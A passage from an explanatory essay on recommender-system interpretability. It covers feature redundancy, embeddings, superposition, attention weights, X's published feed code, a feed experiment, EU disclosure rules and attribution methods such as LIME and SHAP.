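The difference is large because a useful feature's z-score grows with √n. A feature needs a z-score of about 5.3 to stand out among a million. A feature like those in the toy model, which is right 52% of the time on its own, reaches that score with about 11,000 examples. One that is fifty times weaker needs about 28 million, which a large platform may collect within a day. The limit in the rare/weak theory therefore hardly matters for features that vary across most users and posts.

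Even a platform with a great many examples may have few that involve a particular feature. Suppose that half of all users respond to a post, but 52% of those who like a certain page do. To single out that page among a million features, the platform would need data on about 17,000 people who like it. In Kosinski and colleagues' study of Facebook Likes, an average of fewer than 200 users shared each Like. A large platform has many more users, but it also has many more obscure pages, and new posts start with no engagements.

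A recommender that learns an embedding for each user may have to estimate dozens of numbers from a new user's handful of actions. It can also use information from similar users and items, so its predictions need not be bad. But each prediction then depends on many other people's behaviour, which makes it harder to tell which of the new user's own actions was responsible.

Even a large number of examples may not be enough to identify the responsible features when the outcome is hard to predict. The stock-return data had 1.4 million observations and only 144 predictors, but Giannone and colleagues still could not tell which predictors belonged in the model.

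When examples are plentiful and the outcome is reasonably predictable, the remaining obstacle is redundancy among the features. More data make the estimate of each weight more precise, but if the features share hidden causes, the model will still have many small weights. More data also weaken the case for imposing a sparse model. Kolesár and colleagues showed that when examples greatly outnumber features, assuming sparsity adds almost nothing to the precision of a linear regression.

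Redundancy also allows many different models to be about equally good. Suppose nearly everyone who likes a football club's page also follows its account. A model with a weight of 0.6 on the like and none on the follow makes almost the same predictions as one with the weights reversed, or with 0.3 on each. An L1 penalty tends to keep one of the two features, and an L2 penalty tends to divide the weight between them. Small differences in the training data can decide which feature an L1 penalty keeps. Pinterest's three retrained models, which were about equally good on stored data, are a real example.

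A trained model's weights are fixed, so an engineer can check whether it used the like or the follow to recommend a post. If the model used the like, that finding applies only to this version and does not show that the like matters more to the person. After the next retraining, the model may rely on the follow instead and still recommend the same post.

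## How learned representations mix the signals together

In a linear model, each input has its own weight, so an engineer can look up whether a like or a follow contributed more to a recommendation. Large recommenders usually convert their inputs into embeddings before calculating a score, and no part of an embedding represents only the like or only the follow. Matrix factorisation is the simplest method that works this way.

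### Matrix factorisation

Imagine a table with a row for every user, a column for every item and a 1 wherever the user engaged with the item. Nearly all the cells are empty. Matrix factorisation predicts what belongs in them by giving each user a vector u and each item a vector v, both short lists of d numbers, and taking their dot product as the score:

score = u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d

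The designer chooses how many numbers each vector has but not what they stand for, as *Recommender Systems* (2023) points out.

Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, trained such a model on ratings of fashion products on Amazon. Their table had about 1.1 million users and 182,000 items, and they trained on 40% of the users, with vectors of 20 numbers. They counted any rating as an engagement, and for each engagement they drew some user-item pairs without one to serve as negative examples. Training turns each score into a probability p and compares it with the outcome y, which is 1 for an engagement and 0 for a negative example. Leaving aside the L2 penalty on the vectors, each correction has the form

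change in u = s(y − p)v

change in v = s(y − p)u

where s is a small step size. An engagement that had a low predicted probability moves the two vectors in each other's direction, and a negative example that had a high one moves them apart.

The signals begin to mix when training corrects the vectors that represent users and items. When a stranger buys a coat, the coat's vector moves. If you bought the same coat, the stranger's purchase slightly changes the direction of the next correction to your vector. After millions of corrections, no part of your vector can be traced to a single purchase.

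*Deep learning for recommender systems*, by Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, describes a variant that is easier to trace, in which a user's vector is the average of the vectors learned for the videos that person has played. The score is then an exact sum of one term per video, so an engineer can calculate how much each past viewing contributed, but the video vectors are still learned from all users' behaviour.

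### Why the axes have no fixed meaning

If two users and two posts each have a two-dimensional vector, rotating all four vectors by 45 degrees turns each (x, y) into ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2).

| | Original vector | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | (4, 2) | (1.41, 4.24) |
| Ben | (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) |
| Match report | (3, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) |
| Comedy sketch | (1, 3) | (−1.41, 2.83) |

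Ana's original score for the match report is 4 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 14. After the rotation, the two products are 2 and 12, which still add up to 14. The other scores stay the same (10 for Ana and the sketch, 2 and 6 for Ben). An engineer looking at the original vectors might name the first coordinate "interest in football" and credit it with 12 of Ana's 14 points. In the rotated model, the first coordinate supplies only 2 points, although both models make identical recommendations.

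Applying the same rotation to both vectors doesn't change their dot product, which depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. The data therefore provide no basis for choosing one set of axes over another.

As with rotation, the scores stay the same if we multiply the first coordinate of every user by ten and divide the first coordinate of every item by ten. But this rescaling changes the angles between items. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the match report and the sketch, it rises from 0.60 to 0.97. An explanation such as "because you liked a similar post" could therefore depend on arbitrary scaling.

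Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that the form of the L2 penalty determines whether the learned vectors can be rescaled in equally valid ways. Penalizing the user vectors and item vectors separately fixes their scale, but penalizing their product does not. In one extreme case, an equally valid rescaling made every item similar only to itself. Bouhsine (2026) replied in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem comes from the training rather than from cosine similarity. Forcing vectors to have length 1 during training rules out such rescaling in all but degenerate cases, while scaling them to length 1 afterwards does not. Separate penalties and the length constraint both still allow the vectors to be rotated, since rotation doesn't change their length.

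Training can remove the freedom to rotate only by treating the axes differently from other directions. One way is to forbid negative coordinates, which would exclude the rotated vectors in the table. Non-negative matrix factorisation does this, and according to *Top-N recommendations from expressive recommender systems* (2015), it became popular because people can interpret its vectors. Another way is to apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate, such as the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU leaves the original vectors for Ana and Ben unchanged but changes Ben's rotated vector to (0, 1.41), which lowers his score for the sketch from 6 to 4.

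*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls axes of this kind privileged. Concepts are more likely to line up with privileged axes, although they often don't. The axes of embeddings that enter a neural network are usually not privileged, because the first layer multiplies the embeddings by a weight matrix before applying any nonlinear function, and that matrix can compensate for a rotation of the embeddings.

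A training procedure can also depend on the arbitrary axes a model starts with, without giving them a meaning. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) compares pairs of small transformers that computed exactly the same function before training, although one had some of its weights rotated. Plain gradient descent kept each pair equivalent, up to rounding error. With Adam, a popular procedure that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, the two models differed from the first step, and by the end of training the corresponding products of weights differed by 56%.

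### When one feature changes the effect of another

If a user shares posts by an author called Lena only when they are about cats, and shares nothing by anyone else, the author and topic interact, meaning that the effect of the topic depends on the author. The correct score is 1 for Lena's cat posts and 0 for everything else. No weighted sum of the two features can produce these scores. Because neither feature raises the score on its own, both weights would have to be 0, but then Lena's cat posts would also score 0. If the four combinations of author and topic are equally common, the closest weighted sum gives Lena's cat posts 0.75. It also gives 0.25 to Lena's other posts and to other people's cat posts, although the user never shares either.

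Logistic regression can imitate this rule because it can assign a high probability to the highest total and low probabilities to the rest. It fails if the same user also shares other people's posts whenever they are not about cats.

An engineer could add a feature for "by Lena and about cats", but 2,000 features form 1,999,000 pairs and about 1.33 billion triples, so recommenders have to learn which combinations matter. DeepFM, a widely used ranking model, gives every feature a vector and uses the dot product of two vectors as the weight of that pair. With 20 numbers per vector, 40,000 numbers replace nearly two million separate weights. Another model, DCNv2, multiplies features in successive layers, and each layer allows one more feature in a product. *HyFormer* (2026) notes that such models gain less and less from adding layers.

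Sharing numbers in this way makes a pair harder to study in isolation. Any change to Lena's vector, such as one caused by posts about gardening, changes the weights of Lena's pairs with all 1,999 other features.

Interactions between signals make a measurable difference in working systems. In *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) replaced the nonlinear last part of their ranking model with a single weighted sum. The AUC for predicting whether a member would linger on a post fell by 1.20%. Switching to other nonlinear designs lowered it by at most 0.27%.

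A joint effect also raises the problem of how to divide the credit. In the example, Lena's cat post scores 1 and any other post scores 0. Several reasonable rules give different answers:

| Rule for assigning credit | Author | Topic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with this feature alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss when this feature goes missing | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gain when the author comes first, then the topic | 0 | 1 | 1 |
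| Gain when the topic comes first, then the author | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The credits assigned by the first two rules don't add up to the score. The last rule, which gives the Shapley values for this case, assigns credits that do, and it treats the two features alike. But whoever writes the explanation chooses to treat them equally. The model contains one effect that needs both features, and nothing in its computation divides that effect in half. The most useful answer may depend on the comparison a person has in mind. Someone whose feed is already all Lena's posts would probably want to hear about the cats.

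### More concepts than dimensions

In an embedding, a concept such as an interest in football usually corresponds to a pattern across many coordinates, and each coordinate belongs to many patterns. Researchers call this a distributed representation. Superposition is the special case in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

Suppose a two-dimensional embedding has to represent five interests. Each interest has a direction of length 1, and the directions are spaced 72 degrees apart like the corners of a pentagon, in the order football, cooking, gardening, chess and jazz. A user's vector is the sum of the directions for that user's interests. The system checks for an interest by taking the dot product of the user's vector with that interest's direction.

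| Interest | Reading for a user who likes football | Reading for a user who likes football and gardening |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Cooking | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Gardening | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Chess | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Jazz | 0.31 | −0.50 |

For the first user, the readings of 0.31 are interference from the overlap, and a network can remove them by ignoring everything below, say, 0.4. This method fails for the second user, whose highest reading is for cooking even though this person has no interest in it. The vector is identical to that of someone with a moderate interest in cooking and nothing else, so no method could distinguish the two people using only the embedding.

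Such a scheme works well only if people rarely have several of the interests at once. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks adapt to how often concepts occur together. When all five concepts were often present, the network stored the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. In higher dimensions the overlaps can be much smaller, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

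The experiment shows that superposition happens in toy networks, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far this carries over to real ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents it as a hypothesis. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple argument that something similar happens in recommenders. If a user's embedding is the average of the embeddings of their purchases, and 70% of the purchases are typical of dog lovers and 30% of new parents, then the user's embedding is roughly 0.7 times the average dog lover's plus 0.3 times the average new parent's. Those two average embeddings need not be perpendicular, so the interests can interfere with each other even when there are enough dimensions for every interest.

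The Amazon researchers checked this with invented purchase histories for 100,000 users, each with two to six of 75 known interests. For each interest, they found the single coordinate that best picked out the users who had it. With 128 coordinates, only 28% of the users that coordinate ranked highest had the interest, on average. The figure rose to 53% with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each embedding as a few active units. The figure for single coordinates was low partly because the researchers had projected the embeddings onto random axes, but matrix factorisation gives no reason to expect better axes than random ones.

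Users' interests were still largely recoverable from the embeddings. In a further test, Kozaczuk and colleagues trained a transformer on the same histories and fitted the best linear readout from its embeddings to the true interests. The readout's estimates had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with users' real mixtures of interests, compared with 0.85 for embeddings made by simple averaging. However, fitting the readout required knowing the true interests, which an engineer with a real recommender does not know.

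### When a transformer reads the history

Matrix factorisation stores one vector per user, whereas a transformer computes a representation from the user's recent history each time it makes a prediction. LinkedIn's model takes up to 1,000 posts that a member has seen, each followed by an entry for what the member did with it, so a full history has 2,000 entries.

The network combines information from different entries through a mechanism called attention. It computes three vectors for each entry: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of an entry's query with its own key and the key of every earlier entry, and converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1. It then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds them together. Each layer runs several of these computations, called "heads", in parallel, and later layers repeat the process on the previous layer's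 output.

In this way the entry for a like can include information from the post before it, and a later entry can include information from the combination. The effect of a like on the prediction therefore depends on which post it followed and on what else is in the history. After a few layers, the vector at the position of that like also contains information from many other entries. For a full history, one head in one layer computes about two million weights. Even these do not determine the vectors that produced them because, as Singh notes, the queries and keys can rotate together without changing any of the weights.

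LinkedIn's engineers dropped about 80% of the features used by the previous DCNv2-based ranker, and putting them back did not improve the AUC. In live tests, members spent 2.10% more time on the feed, and likes, comments and reshares rose by 3.52%. But a member's history could not fully replace some hand-built features. Adding a post's popularity raised the AUC for predicting lingering by 2.5%, because a member's own history doesn't show how others are reacting to a new post. Removing long-term counts of how members had engaged with each other lowered that AUC by 0.3%, even though the transformer could partly work this out from the history. Meituan's recommender also did worse without some of its hand-built features.

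Most of the numbers on popularity and closeness between members enter LinkedIn's model after the transformer, and the nonlinear final part of the model combines them with the transformer's output. A readable input such as "popular post" is therefore immediately combined with unlabelled ones. The model also receives an embedding of each member's profile, produced by a language model. This embedding raised the AUC by more than 2% for members with fewer than ten recorded actions, but its coordinates are unreadable even before the ranking model uses it.

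According to Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, deep networks at Netflix did not clearly beat well-tuned simpler models on viewing histories alone, but outperformed them once engineers added many features of different types. If that holds elsewhere, much of these models' accuracy comes from combining different kinds of signals, which also makes the signals hard to separate afterwards.

### The dispute over attention weights

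Attention weights look like a ready-made explanation because each past action has one, and the weights are positive and add up to 1. Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues suggested that they could be used to explain individual recommendations.

An attention weight scales an entry's value vector, so it may not match how much the entry changed the prediction. Suppose one past like has a weight of 0.6 and a value vector that would add 0.1 to the score at full weight, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector that would add 2. The first adds 0.06 to the score and the second adds 0.2, so the like with the smaller weight has the larger effect.

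In the best-known criticism, *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that classify text documents and have an older design than the transformer. They compared the attention weights with two direct measures of each word's importance: how sensitive the prediction was to the word, and how much the prediction changed when they removed it. The rankings agreed only weakly. For film reviews, the rank correlation with sensitivity was about 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order. They also searched for different weights that would give the same prediction. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01 with other weights that highlighted "was".

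Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but objected to the second. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights by hand, one document at a time, whereas a trained network computes its weights with parameters that have to work for all documents. The actual weights aren't necessarily arbitrary just because others are possible. Wiegreffe and Pinter regard attention as one explanation among several.

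They supported this by training whole networks to make similar predictions with unusual weights, then giving both the usual and the unusual weights to a simpler model that looked at each word separately. If the usual weights were arbitrary, they should have helped the simpler model no more than the unusual ones. On a task of detecting diabetes from hospital notes, that model scored 0.753 with the usual weights, 0.503 with the unusual ones and 0.404 with equal weights (on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect). The usual weights also gave clearly better results on two sets of reviews, but there was no difference on a fourth task, about types of anaemia.

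This is good evidence that attention weights can carry information about which inputs matter, but weaker evidence that they explain a particular prediction, because a weight can be useful to another model without reflecting how the first model made its prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued that researchers who want to know which inputs mattered should use methods designed to measure that.

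In *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation*, Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026) tested the fidelity of attention weights in recommenders. They sorted each user's past actions by attention weight into about twenty groups, blanked out one group at a time and recorded the predicted probability. They measured this on a second model that had seen such gaps in training, so that the blanked histories would not be unfamiliar. If the weights have high fidelity, blanking the groups with the largest weights should lower the probability most, giving a correlation near −1 between weight and probability. They also tested a version that multiplies each weight by the prediction's sensitivity to it. SASRec and BERT4Rec in the table are two standard transformer recommenders.

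| Model | Data | Attention weights alone | Weights combined with sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transformer | Short videos | +0.93 | −0.83 |
| Basic transformer | Films | −0.95 | −0.99 |
| SASRec | Short videos | +0.38 | −0.95 |
| SASRec | Films | −0.03 | −0.90 |
| BERT4Rec | Short videos | −0.75 | −0.88 |
| BERT4Rec | Films | −0.94 | −0.96 |

The same basic transformer's attention weights were nearly ideal for films but almost exactly backwards for short videos. Combining these weights with sensitivity helped in every case. For the basic transformer, however, the correlation weakened to −0.31 when the video histories grew from 100 actions to 1,000, the number of posts in LinkedIn's histories.

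These results support Jain and Wallace's warning more than they support using attention weights without testing them. They are also consistent with Wiegreffe and Pinter's position, since the weights did well for some models and data. An engineer would have to run such a test on the particular recommender before presenting its attention weights as reasons. Even if the weights did well, they could still be misleading for one person's recommendation, because the correlations come from averages over many users.

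## What the published code of X's feed reveals and leaves out

To run such a test on X's feed, an outsider would need the trained production model, which X had not released as of August 2026. Outsiders have to rely on the code X publishes. The releases have become much more informative since March 2023, but none is enough to work out why a particular user saw a particular post.

### From the first release to the fourth

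The March 2023 release contained the programs that find, rank and mix tweets, as well as code for training the ranking model. Twitter left out the trained models and the records of user behaviour used to train them. For most kinds of rule violation, it also left out the training code for the classifiers that detect offending tweets, because it worried that people would use the code to game the system. The weights of the scoring rule were also missing from the code because engineers change them often and store them elsewhere, so Twitter had to publish them separately.

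Twitter suggested that people train the models on simulated data. Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, called this a valuable exercise for engineers but of limited use for understanding what spreads on Twitter, because a model's behaviour depends more on its training data than on its algorithm. So in 2023 an outsider could learn the weight of a reply, but not the ranker's predicted probability that a given user would reply to a given tweet.

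The January 2026 release covered the rebuilt feed. PPC Land reported that Musk had promised to repeat it every four weeks with notes on what had changed. X supplied scripts for running the search and the ranking model, but anyone using them apparently had to train a model first. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) describes the early releases as mostly a demonstration version. They revealed less than the 2023 release in one respect, because X did not publish the new feed's weights until August. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers did not think the January code would help anyone understand how X works.

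In May 2026 X announced a small trained version of the ranking model, with two layers and embeddings of 256 numbers, and a script that runs the search and then the ranking. The rest of the program was incomplete. Roberg, in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, found more than sixty settings with names but no values, including the weights for a like and a report. Aras, in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, found that a module needed to build requests to the ranking model was missing. Aras's copy of the repository also lacked the code for running the small model, although X's notes list that code as part of the release.

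Even a working copy of the small model could not show why X recommended a post. It would predict how someone with a given history might react to the post, but the production model has different parameters and may base a similar prediction on other parts of that history.

The release of 13 August 2026 brought the codebase to 10 to 15 times its previous size, according to a TechCrunch story excerpted on Slashdot. X published the weights it was using, the rules that filter posts, the code it uses to train and run the ranking model, and synthetic data for experiments. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the repository, lists the main omissions, including the ranking model's live parameters, the instructions for the language model that labels posts, the ad auction, and the code that assembles a user's history. X also replaced several severity thresholds with the placeholder 9.99.

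With the August code, an outsider who knew the model's predictions for a post could calculate its score. But those predictions come from the live model's parameters, and a copy trained on synthetic data will make different predictions. The amount of code is also an obstacle. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* notes that the most widely shared summary, covering 370,523 lines, came from a Grok bot.

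Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it published. In July 2026 Musk promised to open the entire codebase after a security review and to let third parties check it against the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). But the live system keeps changing. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two further changes in October, and the weights Mick listed in December differ from those of August.

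### Following one reply through the code

Bekavac and Mayer tried to trace individual decisions in the older repository, which X had updated in 2025 to add labels from Grok. They started from the finished feed and followed each decision back through the code until they found its source or reached something X had not published. One example is a reply by an author with a paid blue checkmark, scored for a viewer who doesn't follow that author.

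| Step | What the code contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Search | About 35 sources of posts by strangers | Which sources are active and how many posts each supplies |
| First filters | Removal of duplicates, posts already seen and posts over 48 hours old | Nothing |
| Adding information | Requests for the author's verification status, the similarity between viewer and post, and Grok's labels | The services that supply the answers |
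| Ranking | A weighted sum of 15 predictions, and a discount to 56.25% of the score because the post is a reply and by a stranger | The model, the weights and the discount actually in use |
| Later filters | Removal of posts that Grok labels as gore, adult content, spam or violence | Grok's criteria, and whether the filters are on |
| Mixing | Fixed positions for advertisements and other inserted modules | The video product behind one of the modules |

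An outsider can fully reconstruct the first filters, but not the step that estimates how a particular viewer will react to a particular reply. All 30 ranking weights in the published code default to 0.0, so running it with those defaults would give every post a weighted sum of zero. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 such gaps, where code that X runs depends on something X did not publish.

They also found 36 references to settings that no longer exist, all in old code that the current feed never runs. An auditor who doesn't check whether code is still in use may attribute a recommendation to a rule that X has stopped using.

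The treatment of verified authors became harder to trace between the 2023 and 2025 versions. The 2023 code multiplied these authors' scores by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. Narayanan warned that doubling a score does not double a tweet's audience, but outsiders could at least read the rule. The 2025 feed no longer applies this rule. Its ranking model takes the author's verification status as an input, and the code does not show whether this raises or lowers the score.

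### Causes outside the ranking model

If X published everything, including the live parameters and, with a user's permission, that user's complete history, an outsider could repeat the ranking model's calculation for any post. But some of the reasons the user saw the post would be in other parts of the system.

A post can reach the top of the feed only if the search finds it, and its position also depends on which other posts the search finds and the filters let through. In the earlier example, the August weights put a friend's holiday photograph ahead of a combative post about parking. If the photograph is more than 48 hours old, a filter removes it and the parking post moves into first place, even though its own score hasn't changed. Other filters use labels for spam or harmful links. Antipov notes that some of these labels keep a post out of strangers' recommendations but still let the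 author's followers see it.

Rules can also move a post up. The August code lifts some posts less than a day old to around fifteenth or sixteenth place if they have had few views and their authors have few followers. Some of the settings for this boost depend on which experimental group X has put the user in, so two people with identical histories may get different feeds.

Twitter continuously trained its 2023 ranker, so the same user and tweet could get a different prediction a few hours later. To repeat the original calculation, an auditor would need a copy of the parameters from that moment. Retraining also lets other people's reactions affect your feed. According to comments in the August code, a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who reacted, so a post may be missing from your feed partly because a stranger with similar habits reported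 it.

### A feedback loop in numbers

A recommender learns from reactions to posts it selected, and what it learns affects which posts it selects next. Because of this feedback, a chance event early on can permanently affect its recommendations.

Suppose a viewer likes 20% of the cooking posts and 10% of the football posts they see. A very simple recommender starts by showing ten of each. For each topic, it estimates the chance of a like as the share of that topic's posts the viewer has liked so far. From then on, it shows only the topic with the higher estimate, updating after every post.

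The chance that this viewer likes none of the first ten cooking posts is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. The chance that they like at least one of the ten football posts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65.1%. Both happen to 7% of such viewers. The recommender's estimate for cooking is then zero, while its estimate for football may fall but cannot reach zero. It therefore never shows these viewers another cooking post and never corrects its estimate, even though they like cooking posts twice as often as football posts.

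After another thousand posts, such a viewer has typically liked about a hundred football posts and no cooking posts. "You like football posts and have never liked a cooking post" would accurately explain what the recommender computed, but it would leave out the ten unlucky posts at the start and the recommender's decision to stop showing cooking posts.

Showing a few posts on topics with lower estimates can break the loop. If one post in twenty is about cooking, the viewer sees ten cooking posts in the next 200 and likes two of them on average. That brings the estimate to 2 out of 20, level with football, and further cooking posts will tend to push it higher. But the recommender showed those ten posts as an experiment, and nothing in the viewer's history explains them. Real recommenders also use evidence from similar people, so they are less likely to get stuck so completely.

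Following an account creates another loop. It removes the discount applied to strangers' posts, raising the scores of that author's posts by a third under the August settings. The search of followed accounts can then also pick up those posts as candidates. A single recommendation that leads someone to follow a stranger can therefore affect their feed for years.

### Measuring the feed's effect without tracing it

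*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) measured how the feed as a whole affected people, without any help from X. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited active X users in the United States through the polling company YouGov. They randomly assigned each participant to the algorithmic "For You" feed or to a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

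Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithm | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
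| Share of Republican issues among policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Held a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

In the table, all the effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. When all the questions about policy and current events were combined, switching on moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), which would take someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on which party people identified with or on hostility between supporters of the two parties.

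Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in their algorithmic and chronological feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Posts from news organisations made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed and 26.7% of the chronological one.

The experiment also found evidence of the follow loop. People who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. As a result, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in their chronological feeds than in the feeds of those who had never switched. Switching the algorithm off may have had so little effect because people kept the accounts they had found through it. Another possibility is that people who had originally chosen the chronological feed react differently. The researchers adjusted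 for differences in age, education and other recorded characteristics, but could not rule out differences in personality.

Because the experiment assigned feeds at random, the groups should have differed on average only in their feed, so it could measure these effects without tracing any recommendations. But it measured them only across groups. Of every 100 people who switched to the algorithm, about 25 called the Trump investigations unacceptable, and about 20 would have done so anyway. The experiment can't show whose answers the algorithm changed, or which posts were responsible.

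The political effect would have been hard to find by reading the code. The 2025 repository contains a label for each post's political leaning, but Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that uses it for ranking. A feed can favour one side without a rule based on political leaning if, for example, that side's posts attract more of the reactions that the ranking model is trained to predict.

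### What European law requires platforms to disclose

X releases code voluntarily, but the European Union requires some disclosure. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to describe the "main parameters" of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions. Platforms must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, but the article does not require them to explain each recommendation.

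Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of the recommender that does not rely on profiling, and explain the system's design and logic to regulators on request. They must give approved researchers access to non-public data for studying risks to society. Bekavac and Mayer say platforms typically meet their transparency duties with structured documentation, audit reports and negotiated access for researchers. It is less clear whether researchers can demand source code, since the law neither mentions it nor rules it out.

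When X released the August code, it said it wanted people to be able to find out "why they see particular content", according to Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*. The tool that came with the code, "Under the Hood", lets eligible users download a summary of the labels that may have limited the reach of their posts over the past month. Washenko (2026), in *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*, reported that X added legal restrictions to the summary in September. The tool is useful to an author whose audience has suddenly shrunk, but it does not tell a reader why a post appeared in their feed.

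Bekavac and Mayer describe one fine against X under the DSA, which the European Commission imposed in December 2025. The €120 million fine was for failings in the design of the blue checkmark, the advertising repository and researchers' access to data, not in ranking. The Commission has also opened a formal investigation into the risks of Grok in the EU.

Users would learn little about a dense model even if a platform fully complied with Article 27. In the toy model with 2,000 independent weak features, predictions from the full set are correct 98.7% of the time, while predictions from any ten are correct only 56% of the time. A platform that listed ten features in its terms and conditions would leave out nearly everything that makes the model accurate. It could instead list broad categories, such as "posts you have liked" and "accounts you follow". These cover far more of what the model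 uses and remain true after retraining, but they apply to almost every post in the feed, so they can't explain why one post ranked above another.

A short list is better suited to describing the company's own settings. Under the August weights, for example, X could have told users that it values a predicted reply ten times as much as a predicted like, and that it cuts the scores of posts by strangers by a quarter. Both statements are exact and easy to read, and users could learn something about X's priorities from them. If regulators want Article 27 to be informative, they should probably ask for numbers like these first.

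## Dividing a score among its inputs

Unlike outsiders, an engineer inside the company has the live model and the user's full history. The usual way to explain a prediction with this access is an attribution, which divides the model's score for one item among its input features. Every attribution compares the actual input with a baseline that stands for missing information. The three best-known methods differ in the baseline they use and in how they get from it to the actual input.

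### Three methods and their baselines

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates a complicated model near one input with a simple linear one. LIME switches off a random selection of the inputs (some of a user's likes, say), runs the model on the rest, and repeats this thousands of times. It then looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

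where z is one of the altered inputs, f(z) is the real model's score for it, and π(z) is larger the closer z is to the original. The linear model may use at most K features, with K small enough for a person to read the result. Its weights are the attribution. The baseline is whatever "off" means, which for a like is a history without it.

LIME alters the inputs at random, so two runs can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty. Chanson, Labroche and Verdeaux point out in *Towards Local Post-hoc Recommender Systems Explanations* that, with recommenders, switching inputs on and off may also produce a user who no longer resembles the real one. The linear model may then describe how the recommender treats people in general. Their version, LIRE, instead changes the user's ratings by small random amounts, and can also draw on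 real users with similar tastes.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses Shapley values, the rule that gave half the credit to Lena and half to the cats. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in score that each one causes. For d features this gives

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

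where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's average score when only the features in S are known. The baseline is the score with nothing known, which is the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other division has three properties at once:

- The attributions and the baseline add up to the score.
- Missing inputs get no credit.
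- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution doesn't fall.

With 2,000 features there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ sets, a number with 603 digits, so software has to estimate the values from samples.

The proof does not specify what it means for a feature to be unknown. Suppose a model gives a user a score of 1 if they like a football club's page and 0 if they don't, regardless of whether they follow the club's account. Half of all users do both and the rest do neither. A user who does both scores 0.5 above the average, and SHAP divides that 0.5 between the two features. If it fills in unknown features at random from the whole population, the like gets all 0.5. If it fills them in from users who match what is already known, each feature gets 0.25, because knowing that a user follows the account is enough to infer that they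 like the page. The follow gets this credit even though the model doesn't use it. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way and offer the first as an approximation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two methods agree only when the features are independent, which records of behaviour rarely are.

The third method is path integration. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, move in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x and add up each feature's effect along the way:

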